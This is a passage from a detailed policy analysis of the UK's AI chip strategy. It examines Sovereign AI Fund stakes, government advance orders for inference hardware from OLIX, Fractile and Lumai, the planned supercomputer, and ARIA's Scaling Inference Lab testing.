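The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares directly. Its chair, James Wise, said at the April launch that it invests "on commercial terms", and its investments are generally £5m to £10m each, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). The fund's website, Sovereign AI, gives a range of £1m to £10m. Kendall (2026) said in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* that an investment committee chooses the companies "free from political interference". Startups can also get fast visas and up to a million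 hours of GPU time on public supercomputers.

It isn't clear how much the fund has to spend on shares. Ministers launched it with £500m, and *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported another £60m in October. The fund's website gives its size as more than £600m. In April the UK government described a £282m offer of research support from Sovereign AI. If that comes out of the original £500m, only £218m was available for shares at the start, and hardware is just one of six priority areas.

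By November it had invested in four companies connected with AI hardware.

| Announced | Company | Size of the round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Callosum | Not published | Not published |
| 3 August | OLIX | "Nine-figure" | More than $1bn |
| 10 November | Tendrils | $30m | Not published |
| 11 November | Fractile | $720m | $7bn |

Callosum was the fund's first investment and OLIX its fifth. The other three companies listed in Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* in August were Cusp AI, Ineffable and Isomorphic Labs, none of which makes chips. In the OLIX announcement, ministers repeated their hope of winning 5% of a trillion-dollar AI chip market, this time with a link to a source. The source doesn't support the claim, because it is the McKinsey article about the market for all semiconductors.

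The government did not publish the fund's share of the Callosum, OLIX or Fractile investments. Nexithon Technologies gives only the total for Tendrils' round, which the American firm Benchmark led, with the fund among eight other investors. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) notes that the British Business Bank's contribution to Fractile is also undisclosed.

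Shortly before the Fractile deal, the Telegraph reported that the fund would invest "hundreds of millions" of pounds, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. This is hard to believe, because even £200m would be 20 times the fund's stated maximum and about a third of its entire size. The Telegraph may have confused the fund's contribution with the whole round. The bank could have invested much more than the fund, since it committed £100m to the quantum computing company Oxford Quantum Circuits in June.

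If the Sovereign AI Fund kept to its £10m limit, its stakes in Fractile and OLIX are very small. Fractile is worth over £5bn, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), so £10m would buy less than 0.2% of it. The same sum would buy at most about 1.3% of OLIX.

Such small sums also make it doubtful that public money changed much. £10m would be less than 2% of Fractile's round, and the four American firms that led it (Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint) would almost certainly have gone ahead without public money. Supporters of the fund can reply that the state gets a share of any profit, and that a small company like Callosum may value the visas and introductions to government more than the cash. This argument is reasonable for Callosum, which had raised only $10.25m, but much weaker for Fractile. DSIT wanted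 public investment to help companies that private investors find too risky or slow, but by November the largest known rounds that included public money had gone to companies that private investors were competing to fund.

### Help with exports

UK Export Finance, which is meant to help hardware companies sell abroad, can guarantee part of a bank loan, so the taxpayer bears much of the loss if the borrower defaults. A company with a large foreign order could use such a loan to pay its foundry. DSIT is also exploring ways to finance the installation of British hardware in data centres. Lenders usually want a signed contract or steady revenue first, so this financing should be more useful to Fractile or Oriole in 2027 than to Tendrils now.

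Some advanced chips also need an export licence, because a foreign army could use them. The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles applications, has promised to advise startups and design licences around their needs. A startup could lose an important customer while it waits for a licence, but DSIT set no deadline for decisions.

### Whether Britain can keep its chip companies

A main purpose of this investment is to stop promising companies from leaving or selling to foreign buyers, as Graphcore and Alphawave did. In UK Private Capital's *A new chapter of scale, speed and ambition* (2026), the British Business Bank warned that the country could remain "strong at company creation but weak at retention and scale". Suppose a large American chip company offers $15bn for Fractile in 2028.

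The public shareholding would earn the taxpayer a profit from the sale but would not stop it. An investor with 0.2% of a company has almost no influence over it, and startups' shareholder agreements commonly let a large majority force the rest to sell. The government could have asked for a "golden share", a special share with a veto over takeovers. It hasn't announced one for any of these companies, and such a veto would be hard to reconcile with the fund's promise of market terms. The fund has also negotiated rights of first refusal with some startups that use its supercomputer time, but these only let it invest in a later round, not buy the company when someone else bids.

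Playground's London office would not prevent a takeover either. A venture fund eventually has to sell its shares to pay its investors, and a takeover is one of the most common ways to do so. Playground's successes include its investment in MosaicML, an AI company that Databricks later bought. The office may help British companies find customers and investors for later funding rounds, which could make an early sale less tempting. But if a bidder offers a very good price, the fund has a duty to its investors, including the British Business Bank, to take the offer seriously.

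Takeover law is stronger but has a narrower purpose. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI and computing hardware. Ministers can then block the deal or attach conditions, but only to protect national security, not to preserve jobs or tax revenue. So far they have used the law against particular owners rather than against foreign ownership in general. They allowed Japan's SoftBank to buy Graphcore, and when they forced the Chinese-controlled Nexperia to sell the Newport chip plant, an American company bought it.

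Ministers could interpret national security more broadly, especially if British AI chips were running in a national supercomputer or in defence systems. But investors back startups in the hope of selling at a profit, and they would offer less at the start if they expected the government to block the highest bidder. American firms led Fractile's funding round, so a strict policy on foreign buyers could make it harder for startups like Fractile to raise money in Britain.

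The government defines a British company loosely. The startups that Sovereign AI supports must have their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or "a large proportion of their talent" in the UK, but their ownership doesn't matter. Sovereign AI pays the legal fees of startups that convert to UK companies, but a UK company can still have foreign shareholders or accept a foreign bid. Graphcore, which is owned by SoftBank and has a growing staff in Bristol, would still qualify by this standard.

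That standard is probably the realistic one. Fractile has pledged £100m for expansion in Britain, including a site in Bristol where engineers will build its chips into complete systems, according to City AM's *Fractile pledges £100m UK expansion amid AI chip push*. Experienced engineers who live near Bristol are hard to move, so a new owner would have good reason to leave them there, but it could move profits and control much more easily. Ministers said the Fractile investment would help ensure the returns "directly benefit British workers", but the public stake is so small that those workers will benefit mainly through their jobs, and most of the profit will go to the American investors.

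### When the state is both shareholder and customer

OLIX and Fractile received public investment and then won government orders for their chips, announced on 6 December. Fractile received its investment less than four weeks before the order. This sequence was consistent with DSIT's plan for the Sovereign AI Fund to prepare companies for work on public supercomputers. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* also advertises a separate scheme of up to £180m in government contracts for startups and small companies. One of the scheme's first four challenges is to make public computers more efficient.

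There is a good argument for the government both buying from a startup and owning shares in it. A government order can make a startup much more valuable, because it shows other buyers that a demanding customer trusts the product. If the government owns shares, taxpayers get part of that increase, which would otherwise all go to private shareholders. Investment staff who have studied the company closely can also warn the government's buyers about delays or technical problems. A startup with both an order and enough capital is also more likely to deliver.

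Stakes of this size, however, bring little financial benefit. If an order added £500m to a company's value, a 1% stake would be worth £5m more.

The main objection is that officials who have backed a company could be tempted to favour it over a better bidder, or to accept chips that fall short of the specification. The state's stake is small, so the financial temptation is too, but the political temptation is greater. Narayan and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, have publicly praised Fractile as a British success, and it would embarrass them if officials then rejected its chips for a national supercomputer. Rival companies may decide that the competition isn't worth entering. Private buyers could also dismiss the order as a sign of quality if they think Fractile won it through its connections. If the chip failed, the state would lose money on its shares and have a computer without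 the hardware it needs.

None of this shows that OLIX or Fractile won unfairly. They were among the best-funded British inference companies, and Hazell had named both as likely candidates in June, before the fund invested in either. Lumai also won an order, though the fund had announced no investment in it. The independent investment committee gives the fund some protection from ministers, but it doesn't prevent the fund's investments from influencing purchasing decisions. Precise performance targets, set before anyone bids and tested by people with no stake in the companies, would do more to keep the roles of investor and buyer separate.

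## The supercomputer and the government's advance order for chips

The hardware that OLIX, Fractile and Lumai agreed to supply in December will go into the plan's £750m supercomputer. The machine will join Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn and Zenith in Cambridge in the AIRR, which researchers, small companies and public bodies use for free. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026), Walter Goodwin of Fractile named the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as a future user.

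### A machine with several kinds of chip

Isambard-AI has 5,444 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), and they do nearly all of its AI work. The new machine will have a core of established, general-purpose AI hardware, which DSIT calls the "spine". It will also have several modules of chips designed for inference, as well as storage, fast networking and software that divides the work among the parts.

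Suppose a group of chemists wants an AI agent to look for better battery materials. They first adapt a model on the spine's GPUs, which are good at training. The agent then reads thousands of research papers, which is mostly prefill, and writes its proposals, which is decode. To check each proposal, it runs an ordinary simulation program. The coordinating software would send each job to whichever module does it fastest or with the least electricity. On a machine with only GPUs, most of the arithmetic units would be idle while the agent wrote.

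The drawback of mixing chips is complexity, because data has to travel between modules, each kind of chip needs its own programs, and the buyer has to guess years ahead how much of each kind researchers will want. Callosum makes software for this problem, and in the plan DSIT described its work as enabling systems like the new supercomputer. The December orders did not include Callosum.

DSIT specified the machine's size by its electricity supply. The first part will need up to 10 megawatts (MW) in early 2028, and the whole machine will need 20 to 30MW in the 2029–30 financial year. Each H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so Isambard-AI's GPUs need at most 3.8MW. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. On that estimate, the new machine's chips would be rated at 10 to 15MW in total, roughly three to four times as much as Isambard-AI's. They should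 do far more than four times the computation, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The call for hosts contains no target for computing speed, perhaps because the usual measure, exaflops, suits this machine badly. Ministers want the AIRR to reach 420 AI exaflops by 2030. Exaflops measure arithmetic speed, and GPUs already have more of that than they need during decode. A module with less arithmetic capacity but much faster memory could serve many more users and still add little to the total. Officials trying to reach 420 exaflops as cheaply as possible would probably buy more GPUs.

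The other £750m supercomputer, in Edinburgh, is meant for scientific simulations, such as those of the climate or new materials. These repeat a calculation many times, and small rounding errors can build up, so they usually need 64-bit numbers. AI models can often run on numbers of 4 to 16 bits. A chip built for inference would therefore be of little use in Edinburgh, and the UK government describes the two systems as complementary.

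### Finding a host

Organisations that wanted to host the AI supercomputer had until 10 August 2026 to tell DSIT. A research organisation with experience of running large national computing services must lead each bid, so a commercial data centre company can take part only as a partner. DSIT published the following criteria without weights.

| Area | What a host would need to show |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Power, space and high-density cooling on time, a fast link to research networks, and security certificates by December 2028 |
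| Delivery | Support from senior managers, recent experience of a similar national system, and experience with novel hardware |
| Value for money | Reasonable costs for construction, energy, maintenance and user support |
| Strategic value | Benefits for national skills and resilience, sustainable operation, and a good spread of facilities across the country |

The August exercise did not commit DSIT to anything. Officials planned to study the replies and might then invite a shortlist to a separate competition. The technology secretary was to make the final choice, but that post disappeared with DSIT in July, so the decision presumably now belongs to the business department. Ministers do not appear to have named a host by 8 December, when the Cabinet Office wrote only that they were "advancing" the supercomputer.

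By then early 2028 was little more than a year away. Getting a large new grid connection in Britain often takes longer than that, let alone putting up a building, so a site with spare power and space has a big advantage. Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh are the obvious candidates because they already run national machines, although the wish to spread facilities around the country counts against them.

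The choice of site will also affect how much computing the government gets for its money. The £350m that DSIT set aside for the spine has to cover the data centre too. New data centres in Britain cost very roughly £10m per megawatt. At that rate, a 25MW site would cost £250m, leaving £100m for established hardware, less than the government has committed to the three startups. If the host already had a suitable building, much more could be left for hardware.

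Another problem is that the £750m may not cover running costs. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, a machine drawing 25MW all year would use about £44m of electricity. That cost is a good reason to want more efficient chips, whoever makes them.

### How an advance market commitment works

The government ordered the startups' hardware through an advance market commitment, which is meant for products that customers would probably want but that companies and their investors hesitate to develop without a buyer.

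The buyer begins by writing a specification. For an inference machine, this might be the number of tokens a second it must produce from a certain model, and the most electricity it may use. The buyer then promises to spend a fixed sum on hardware that meets the specification, and signs contracts with one or more companies. A company can show its contract to investors when it raises money to finish the chip and have it made. The buyer tests the finished hardware and must pay if it passes, even if something better has become available, but can keep its money if the hardware fails.

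A research grant, unlike an advance commitment, pays the company whether or not its idea succeeds. An advance commitment is therefore safer for taxpayers, but it is much less help to a company that can't afford to build a prototype.

The best-known precedent is a 2009 commitment by Britain, four other governments and the Gates Foundation to spend $1.5bn on pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses in return for supplying later ones cheaply. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder later found that pneumococcal vaccine coverage in those countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is encouraging evidence that a promised market leads companies to expand production, but weaker evidence that it leads them to invent things,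 because the pneumococcal vaccines already existed or were close to completion.

Ministers modelled the chip scheme on a more recent case, Britain's purchase of Covid vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. In 2020 the government ordered seven different vaccines before it knew which would work, and it paid some of the money in advance, so taxpayers shared the cost of failures. The comparison is imperfect because a good pneumococcal vaccine is useful for many years, while the best chip of 2026 may be ordinary by 2028.

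### When an order changes an investor's decision

An example with invented numbers shows how an order can get a chip built. Suppose a chip costs £80m to develop and has a 50% chance of working. If it works and the company finds a first buyer, others will follow and the company will earn £300m after production costs. Without a first buyer, it will earn nothing. The company has only a 40% chance of finding one, because data centre operators don't want to be the first to depend on an unfamiliar chip.

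The expected return is 0.5 × 0.4 × £300m = £60m. This is £20m less than the cost of development, so sensible investors turn the company down.

Now the government promises to buy the chip if it works, which raises the chance of finding a first buyer to 80%. Some risk remains because the chip might work but arrive too late or narrowly miss the specification. The expected return becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × £300m = £120m, and the project goes ahead. The government's order could be worth far less than £300m, since its main effect is to bring in other customers.

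An advance order covers the risk that nobody will buy a good chip, but not the risk that the chip won't work. The design still has a 50% chance of working. If that chance were really 25%, the expected return with the order would be £60m, and the investors would still refuse.

The order also achieves little if the company would have found a buyer anyway. In this example, the project is worth funding once the chance of finding a first buyer passes about 53%. A company that already has a 60% chance expects to earn £90m and would develop the chip without the order, though the order might still get the government a good computer.

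The government can also undo much of the good its promise does by taking a long time to sign contracts. If the £300m arrives four years after the investment and investors want 10% a year, the £120m is worth about £82m to them today. The project would then barely break even, and another year's delay would make it lose money.

### From a £100m offer to three contracts

The UK government aimed its first offer, in November 2025, at "promising UK start-ups" that were struggling to get started. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, Narayan (2025) added that the government would spend up to £100m on chips for public supercomputers once companies had reached a performance benchmark. Kendall admitted that the sum "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending, but argued that Britain was showing leadership where it could be world-leading.

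In June 2026 DSIT raised the commitment to £150m and promised to award it "this summer". Officials repeated the promise in late July, but the business department did not announce the contracts until 6 December. The change of government and the break-up of DSIT may explain the delay.

The contracts total £146.8m, which is 98% of the money available. Lumai's chief executive, Xianxin Guo, said the government had selected the company's Iris servers, so Lumai will supply complete machines and not just chips.

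The announcement leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the deal. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade did not say how it split the money among the three companies. An equal split would give each about £49m. The department also gave no quantities, delivery dates or payment terms, so it isn't clear whether the companies will be paid anything before their hardware passes its tests.

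The department also did not describe those tests. In June the UK government wrote that the winning hardware would have to outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware", without specifying the task or the date. Both could change the result. A decode chip might beat a GPU at producing tokens for one user but lose to it when serving hundreds at once. Hardware that beats the best GPU of mid-2026 may still be slower than the best one on sale in early 2028, when the first part of the supercomputer is due to open.

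More information may come out in 2027. The Procurement Act 2023 generally requires public bodies to publish contracts worth more than £5m and to set at least three performance indicators for each, though they can withhold commercially sensitive parts of the contracts.

Ministers said the orders would lead to 450 jobs, but did not explain how they had reached this number or when the jobs would exist. If an engineer costs an employer £100,000 a year, 450 would cost £45m a year. The contracts would cover their pay for a little over three years, with nothing left to manufacture the hardware. Most of these jobs must therefore depend on investors' money or on sales to other customers. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, attributed the jobs more broadly to "our support for the chip industry". Some of the jobs would probably have existed without the orders, since Fractile had just raised $720m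 to expand.

The same doubt applies to the chips. An order of £49m would be less than a tenth of Fractile's latest funding round, and Anthropic was already a possible customer. To deliver by early 2028, a company also needs a well-advanced design by the end of 2026, because manufacturing, packaging and testing alone can take most of a year. This suggests that the winners were developing their hardware anyway.

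In the ministers' favour, they had publicly promised an order since November 2025, so investors could have taken it into account long before anyone signed a contract. Lumai appears to have raised far less than Fractile, so an order could matter much more to it. Unlike investment, the order will also put the three companies' hardware to work on a wide range of real research for people who didn't design it, and other customers will be able to ask those people how it went.

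### Whether the orders had to go to British companies

Raconteur objected that nothing reserved the chip money for British firms, and in June that was correct. Ministers had written only that they "want to see" British-designed chips in the machine and that British firms were "well placed to compete" for the first £150m. They didn't suggest that British firms had any advantage in competing for the later £250m.

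The objection did not matter in the first round, because all three winners are British by the government's definition. By 8 December the Cabinet Office was listing the contracts under the heading "Buying British".

Ministers probably couldn't have given a guarantee in June. Britain belongs to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, along with the United States, the European Union, Japan and Taiwan. Members generally have to treat one another's companies equally in large government purchases, and the Procurement Act puts similar duties into British law. There are exceptions, including for national security and some kinds of research. Unless one applied, an American chip company that lost to a British one because of its nationality could have sued the government.

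A department can still write a specification that suits domestic companies. DSIT asked for novel inference hardware that was not yet commercially developed, which made the order less suitable for companies whose products were already on sale, such as Nvidia, and perhaps Cerebras and Groq. A foreign startup at the same stage as Fractile could have bid, and some may have. The business department did not name the losing bidders.

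Research contracts are another way to favour British companies, because research services are often outside the trade rules. That probably explains why Sovereign AI can so openly describe its own scheme of government contracts as a route for "Britain's most ambitious AI companies". Its website gives the scheme's value as up to £100m on one page and up to £180m on another.

It is harder to establish how much of the £146.8m will stay in the country. The three companies do much of their design work in Britain, but some of the money will go to foreign foundries and memory makers, and American investors own large parts of Fractile. A rule on suppliers' nationality would not change this unless ministers also required the chips to be made in Britain, and no British factory could make leading-edge processors.

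The government also has good reasons not to insist on British chips. Researchers need the supercomputer to be fast and reliable, and a supplier with a guaranteed order has less reason to make its chips so. An order won against foreign rivals also impresses private customers more. American buyers would give the order much less weight if they suspected that Fractile had won it because it is British.

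### The next £250m

The second purchase, for the supercomputer's later phase, will be a harder test for British companies. In June the government described the £250m as money for buying more chips "as the most promising technologies mature". That wording no longer excludes products already on the market, so American inference companies with several years of sales could be strong bidders.

The £250m gives the three winners a chance to sell second-generation hardware, or more of their first-generation hardware. DSIT gave no date for the competition and did not promise to divide the money among several suppliers.

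The best time to hold it would be after the first modules have been running for a few months. Officials would then know how fast the chips run for real users, how often they break down and how much work they take to program. If the first phase opens in early 2028, officials could collect this evidence and sign contracts around the end of that year, leaving about a year for delivery and almost no slack for delays.

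### Selling through the cloud

One supercomputer needs a limited number of chips, so DSIT pointed to the multi-billion-pound National Cloud Infrastructure Programme as a source of larger and more regular sales. Public bodies increasingly rent their computing from cloud companies, and DSIT expects them to need more AI capacity as officials use AI more. It isn't obvious how British hardware companies will benefit, because the cloud company usually chooses the chips. A startup would have to persuade a firm such as Amazon or Google, both of which design their own AI chips, to install a rival's. The government could help by setting speed or energy-use requirements that suit British hardware, or by paying for a separate British-designed section of the cloud. If even 5% of £2bn went on British hardware, it would come to £100m, or about two thirds of the December orders. But DSIT did not commit itself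 to either approach, and set no share of spending, minimum order or start date.

The government plans to rent £250m of cloud computing for the AIRR in a separate purchase. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, a notice to suppliers, calls for one main supplier to subcontract to a range of cloud companies and connect their services to the AIRR's existing website for users. Renting adds computing power quickly, before the new machine is ready, but this arrangement does not favour unusual chips.

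### If the chips arrive late or underperform

New chips are often late. If the three companies' chips aren't ready by early 2028, the spine can open without them, and researchers will still get extra computing power from established hardware. This design is sensible because the government would lose less than if it had relied on new technology for the whole machine, though it would be paying for unused power connections and floor space.

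The building could also be late, which might hurt the companies more. Lumai, for example, might finish its servers on time but find that the host has no electricity for them. If the contract makes payment depend on tests at the final site, Lumai would have to pay its suppliers before it was paid itself. A fair contract would let the company prove its hardware works somewhere else, such as at the Scaling Inference Lab. The business department has not said whether these contracts allow this.

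The government would face a harder decision if the hardware worked but missed its targets. Suppose a module has to be twice as fast as a GPU system and turns out to be 1.6 times as fast. The government could refuse it, accept it at a lower price or give the company another six months. Refusing would protect taxpayers and make later promises more credible, but it could ruin a small company and waste a machine that is still faster than the GPU system. A contract that tied the price to performance from the start would avoid much of this problem, and officials wouldn't have to improvise under pressure from ministers who have praised the company in public.

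Ordering from three companies spreads the risk. If each has a 50% chance of success, as in the invented example, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance that all three succeed is also only 12.5%, so the government should expect at least one to fail. But the companies share some risks. A memory shortage, a crisis in Taiwan or a change in how AI models work could hurt several of them at once, so the chance that all three fail is probably higher than 12.5%.

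Even good hardware can go unused, because most AI researchers write their programs for Nvidia's GPUs and few will spend weeks rewriting them for a module that exists in one place. But the AIRR is free, which makes people more willing to experiment. Many also only want to run a popular model without touching the chip's software, and the operator could prepare those models in advance. DSIT asked potential hosts how they would help to install, test and operate the novel hardware, so officials have at least thought about the problem.

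A long delay would do the most damage to the second purchase. If the first modules started work in 2029 instead of 2028, officials would have to choose suppliers for the £250m before they had seen the chips in use, or finish the whole supercomputer late. They might reasonably decide to buy proven products, which would mostly be American.

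## Research grants, test facilities and training

British companies are more likely to win the next £250m order if they have working chips when it opens. DSIT set aside £218m, about a fifth of the plan, for work that comes before a sale: £120m for innovation, £18m for hardware security and £80m for skills. By December the main test laboratory was running, but most grants for new hardware seem to have got no further than calls for applications.

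### What the £120m for innovation pays for

In its launch press release, the UK government allocated the whole £120m to the AI Hardware Innovation Programme. DSIT's more detailed plan includes the Scaling Inference Lab's extra money in that £120m, which is probably correct. The Lab's share has since risen by £5m. If the increase came out of the £120m, up to £95m remains for grants.

UKRI and the UK Semiconductor Centre are helping to design the programme. DSIT listed four kinds of support: help with prototypes, joint research projects, grants for very young companies, and "mission-driven programmes", which would presumably set applicants a particular technical problem. Companies must be based in the UK but don't have to be British-owned. The programme covers every stage from a feasibility study to a prototype the company has tested.

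The clearest example so far is the UK government's *Investor Partnerships*, a call for applications from Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that gives grants to businesses. It offers up to £15m to small companies working on semiconductors or on connectivity technologies such as 6G. The business and culture departments are funding it together, so only some of the £15m will go to chips. Innovate UK says the call contributes to the AI Hardware Plan and gives priority to chip projects that fit the plan's goals. The business department's share therefore probably comes from the £120m.

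Before a company can apply for a grant, it needs a private investor that Innovate UK has already approved. Suppose a small startup wants to spend £2m on a prototype inference chip. Innovate UK will pay up to 45% of a small company's costs for this kind of work, which here is £900,000. If the startup receives the full amount, private investors must put in at least twice that, or £1.8m. For earlier, more speculative projects, which can cost up to £1m, Innovate UK will pay up to 70%, and private investors need only match the grant. Both kinds of project must last between 6 and 18 months.

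The company must do the work in Britain. It can use a foreign subcontractor if it explains why no British one would do, but Innovate UK won't accept a lower price alone as a reason. A chip designer that needs a leading-edge foundry should find it easy to justify using a foreign one, because Britain has none.

If every project received the largest grant, £900,000, the £15m would pay for only 16 projects. The Council for Science and Technology estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs at least $50m, about 40 times that grant. The money is therefore better suited to designing a simple chip or one part of a larger design, or to testing an idea on a shared wafer.

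Requiring a private investor protects public money because the investor has to risk at least as much as the taxpayer. The requirement also rules out companies that no investor will back, although DSIT wanted the plan to help companies at the stage when investors hesitate. Innovate UK tries to judge whether each grant will make a difference, but it relies on information from the investor. An investor who wants the company to get a grant is unlikely to volunteer that it could manage without the money.

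### Whether the £35m for energy-efficient computing is part of the £120m

It isn't clear whether the £120m includes the £35m of research calls that the Cabinet Office reported in December. The Cabinet Office presented the calls as progress on the plan, and the £120m is the only part where they would naturally fit. But the same list of achievements included investments by the Sovereign AI Fund, which was never part of the £1.1bn, so the list is only weak evidence that the plan funded the calls.

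UKRI's *Transformative sustainable AI technologies (Grant)* offers up to £10m for speculative research into AI that uses less energy and fewer materials, and its suggested topics include efficient processors. The call may be part of the £35m, but UKRI is running it under its own AI programme, which suggests that at least some of the money comes from elsewhere. Funding still depends on approval of a full business case.

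How much of the £35m comes out of the £120m innovation budget matters a lot to chip companies. If all of it does, it and the Lab's £25m would take half the budget, leaving £60m for everything else. The UKRI call is for universities and other research organisations, so a startup could take part only as a partner.

Under that call, each project can cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80%, or £482,000. The call's budget is enough for about 20 projects of the maximum size. Projects start on 1 February 2027 and last up to two years. UKRI accepts that some will fail, and doesn't expect a product or a new company by the end. It won't pay for any piece of equipment worth more than £25,000. Researchers could use the money to simulate a new kind of processor or perhaps build a small part of one, but they would need other funding to make an advanced chip.

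### How the Scaling Inference Lab tests new hardware

ARIA launched a research programme in 2024 to find out whether new hardware could make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. It began with 12 projects on new ways of computing, faster networks and software for modelling whole systems. ARIA's September article *Scaling Compute* (2026) notes that a component's gains in the laboratory can shrink in a complete machine, which also needs memory, networking, software, power and cooling.

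ARIA set up the Scaling Inference Lab to measure the difference. CommonAI (2026), which builds shared computing infrastructure for startups and researchers, announced in February that it would run the Lab inside working data centres. It received the first £16m of ARIA's £50m.

According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* web page, each test rack contains one unproven technology, such as a new processor, memory or network. This way, if the rack performs better or worse than a commercial system, the engineers have a good idea why. ARIA pays to assemble and test the rack, and the company matches this with money or engineering work. CommonAI plans to build a new rack every six months.

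To test a new processor, engineers would probably start by connecting it to ordinary servers and a network, then get the software working well enough to run existing AI models. They can learn a lot from this step alone, because a chip that needs months of programming to run a popular model is hard to sell. Outside users would then run real work on the rack. The engineers would measure how many tokens it produces each second, how long each user waits and how much electricity the whole rack uses, and compare the results with those of a commercial system.

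TEAS, a benchmark that ARIA funded under the same programme, gives a good idea of what careful measurement involves, though the Lab may use other tests. *TEAS Bench* (2026), from Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre, EPCC, explains that the benchmark uses prompts of realistic, varying lengths. It includes AI agents that call on other programs, and records the time they spend waiting for those programs separately from the model's computing time. It compares hardware at both rental and purchase prices, and checks the accuracy of the answers only to confirm that the run worked. The researchers found that the cheapest chip and the fastest were "rarely the same". They plan to add measured energy use, which TEAS does not yet include.

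A new processor can save a smaller share of the whole rack's power than of its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rack draws 60 kilowatts, 40 of them for its processors, and produces 30,000 tokens a second, so each token takes 2 joules. A startup's new processor works at the same speed on half the power, so the startup can truthfully advertise a 50% saving. If the rest of the rack still needs 20 kilowatts, the total falls from 60 to 40 kilowatts. The operator therefore saves a third, and each token takes 1.33 joules.

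Speed works in a similar way. If arithmetic takes up 40% of the time needed for an answer, a processor that does arithmetic ten times faster will cut a 10-second answer to 6.4 seconds. ARIA notes that an improvement can also become more valuable in a full system. A faster network, for example, can shorten the time every processor in the rack spends waiting.

ARIA has named partners for four test systems, which it calls clusters.

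| Cluster | Partner | What the Lab wants to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quettaflop AI | Whether a model divided into stages can run well on older or cheaper GPUs |
| 2 | Callosum | Whether software can divide work well among different kinds of chip |
| 3 | Oriole Networks | Whether an optical network can remove delays between chips |
| 4 | Lumai | Whether a processor that computes with light works well in a full system |

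If CommonAI builds four clusters one after another, it will finish in about early 2028, when the first part of the new supercomputer is due to open. A company that joins the queue now might get its results in time for the £250m purchase, but not for the first modules. Of the three companies that won orders in December, only Lumai is on the list, so the government evidently didn't require bidders to go through the Lab first.

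### Oriole, AMD and the results so far

Oriole announced its project with AMD on 8 June, the day DSIT published the plan. SiliconANGLE's *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (2026) reports that the Lab's system will connect AMD's GPUs and CPUs through Oriole's optical network, the first commercial use of the technology.

Oriole claims that its network will cut core power by 81% and leave GPUs idle less than 1% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A UK startup says it can cut data centre network power*. The reduction in idle time could be far more valuable than the power saving. If the network uses 10% of a data centre's electricity, an 81% cut would save about 8% of the total. But if GPUs now spend 30% of their time waiting for data from one another, reducing this to 1% would let the same GPUs do 41% more work.

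The actual gain will depend on the workload. A small model that fits on a few chips sends little data across the network, so it would benefit much less than a very large one. A better network also won't speed up work limited by a GPU's own memory, as decode usually is.

These figures come from Oriole, and the Lab has not yet confirmed them. In June, IEEE ComSoc's *Oriole Networks photonic networking platform to be integrated with AMD GPUs/CPUs* described the work as a multi-year collaboration still moving towards deployment. The Cabinet Office wrote in December that the Lab was "already running real workloads on British hardware", but gave no figures. ARIA and CommonAI do not appear to have published any measurements from the Lab by then.

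ARIA says Lumai's technology can cut data centre power use by 90% and process data 50 times faster. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* reports that ARIA will install the technology in the Lab, so these figures seem to predate any test there. Lumai would have to save energy on memory, networking and cooling as well as arithmetic to cut a whole data centre's power use by 90%, and this kind of claim can be tested on a full rack.

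Buyers will trust the Lab more if it publishes disappointing results as well as good ones. Publishing the disappointing ones could be awkward because the companies help pay for their own tests, the Sovereign AI Fund owns shares in Callosum, and the government has already ordered Lumai's servers.

Ministers announced £25m for the Lab on 8 December, modestly more than the "at least" £20m DSIT had promised. This brings the Lab's known public funding to £75m. The new money should allow it to run tests for more companies and build larger systems, which can reveal faults, especially in networks, that appear only when many machines work together.

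### The AIRR Foundry at Durham

On the same day, ministers announced £9.8m for the AIRR Foundry at Durham University. The Cabinet Office describes it as a specialist supercomputer where British companies can show possible customers and investors their hardware running real AI workloads. Despite its name, the Foundry won't manufacture chips.

The Foundry sounds a lot like the Scaling Inference Lab, and ministers didn't explain the difference in detail. Most likely, the two serve companies at different stages. In the Lab, engineers test whether an unproven technology works in a full system, then move on to the next experiment. The Foundry could run more mature hardware for longer as part of a research computer.

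A data centre operator would learn different things from this, such as how often the hardware breaks down over a year and whether ordinary technicians can maintain it. Durham already runs COSMA, a supercomputer for cosmology, so it has staff who know this kind of work. The Foundry might also help with the government's own orders, because Lumai, OLIX or Fractile could perhaps prove their hardware at Durham if the building for the £750m supercomputer is late.

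The Foundry will be small. Its £9.8m is 1.3% of the main supercomputer's price, and a single rack of the best Nvidia hardware costs several million dollars, so it can probably hold only a few racks. That is enough to demonstrate a product but not to test how hundreds of racks behave together.

### Memory safety and CHERI

DSIT allocated a separate £18m to hardware security research shared between companies, universities and government. It was especially interested in flaws in how computers protect their memory, and in CHERI, a British-developed technology that can prevent many of them.

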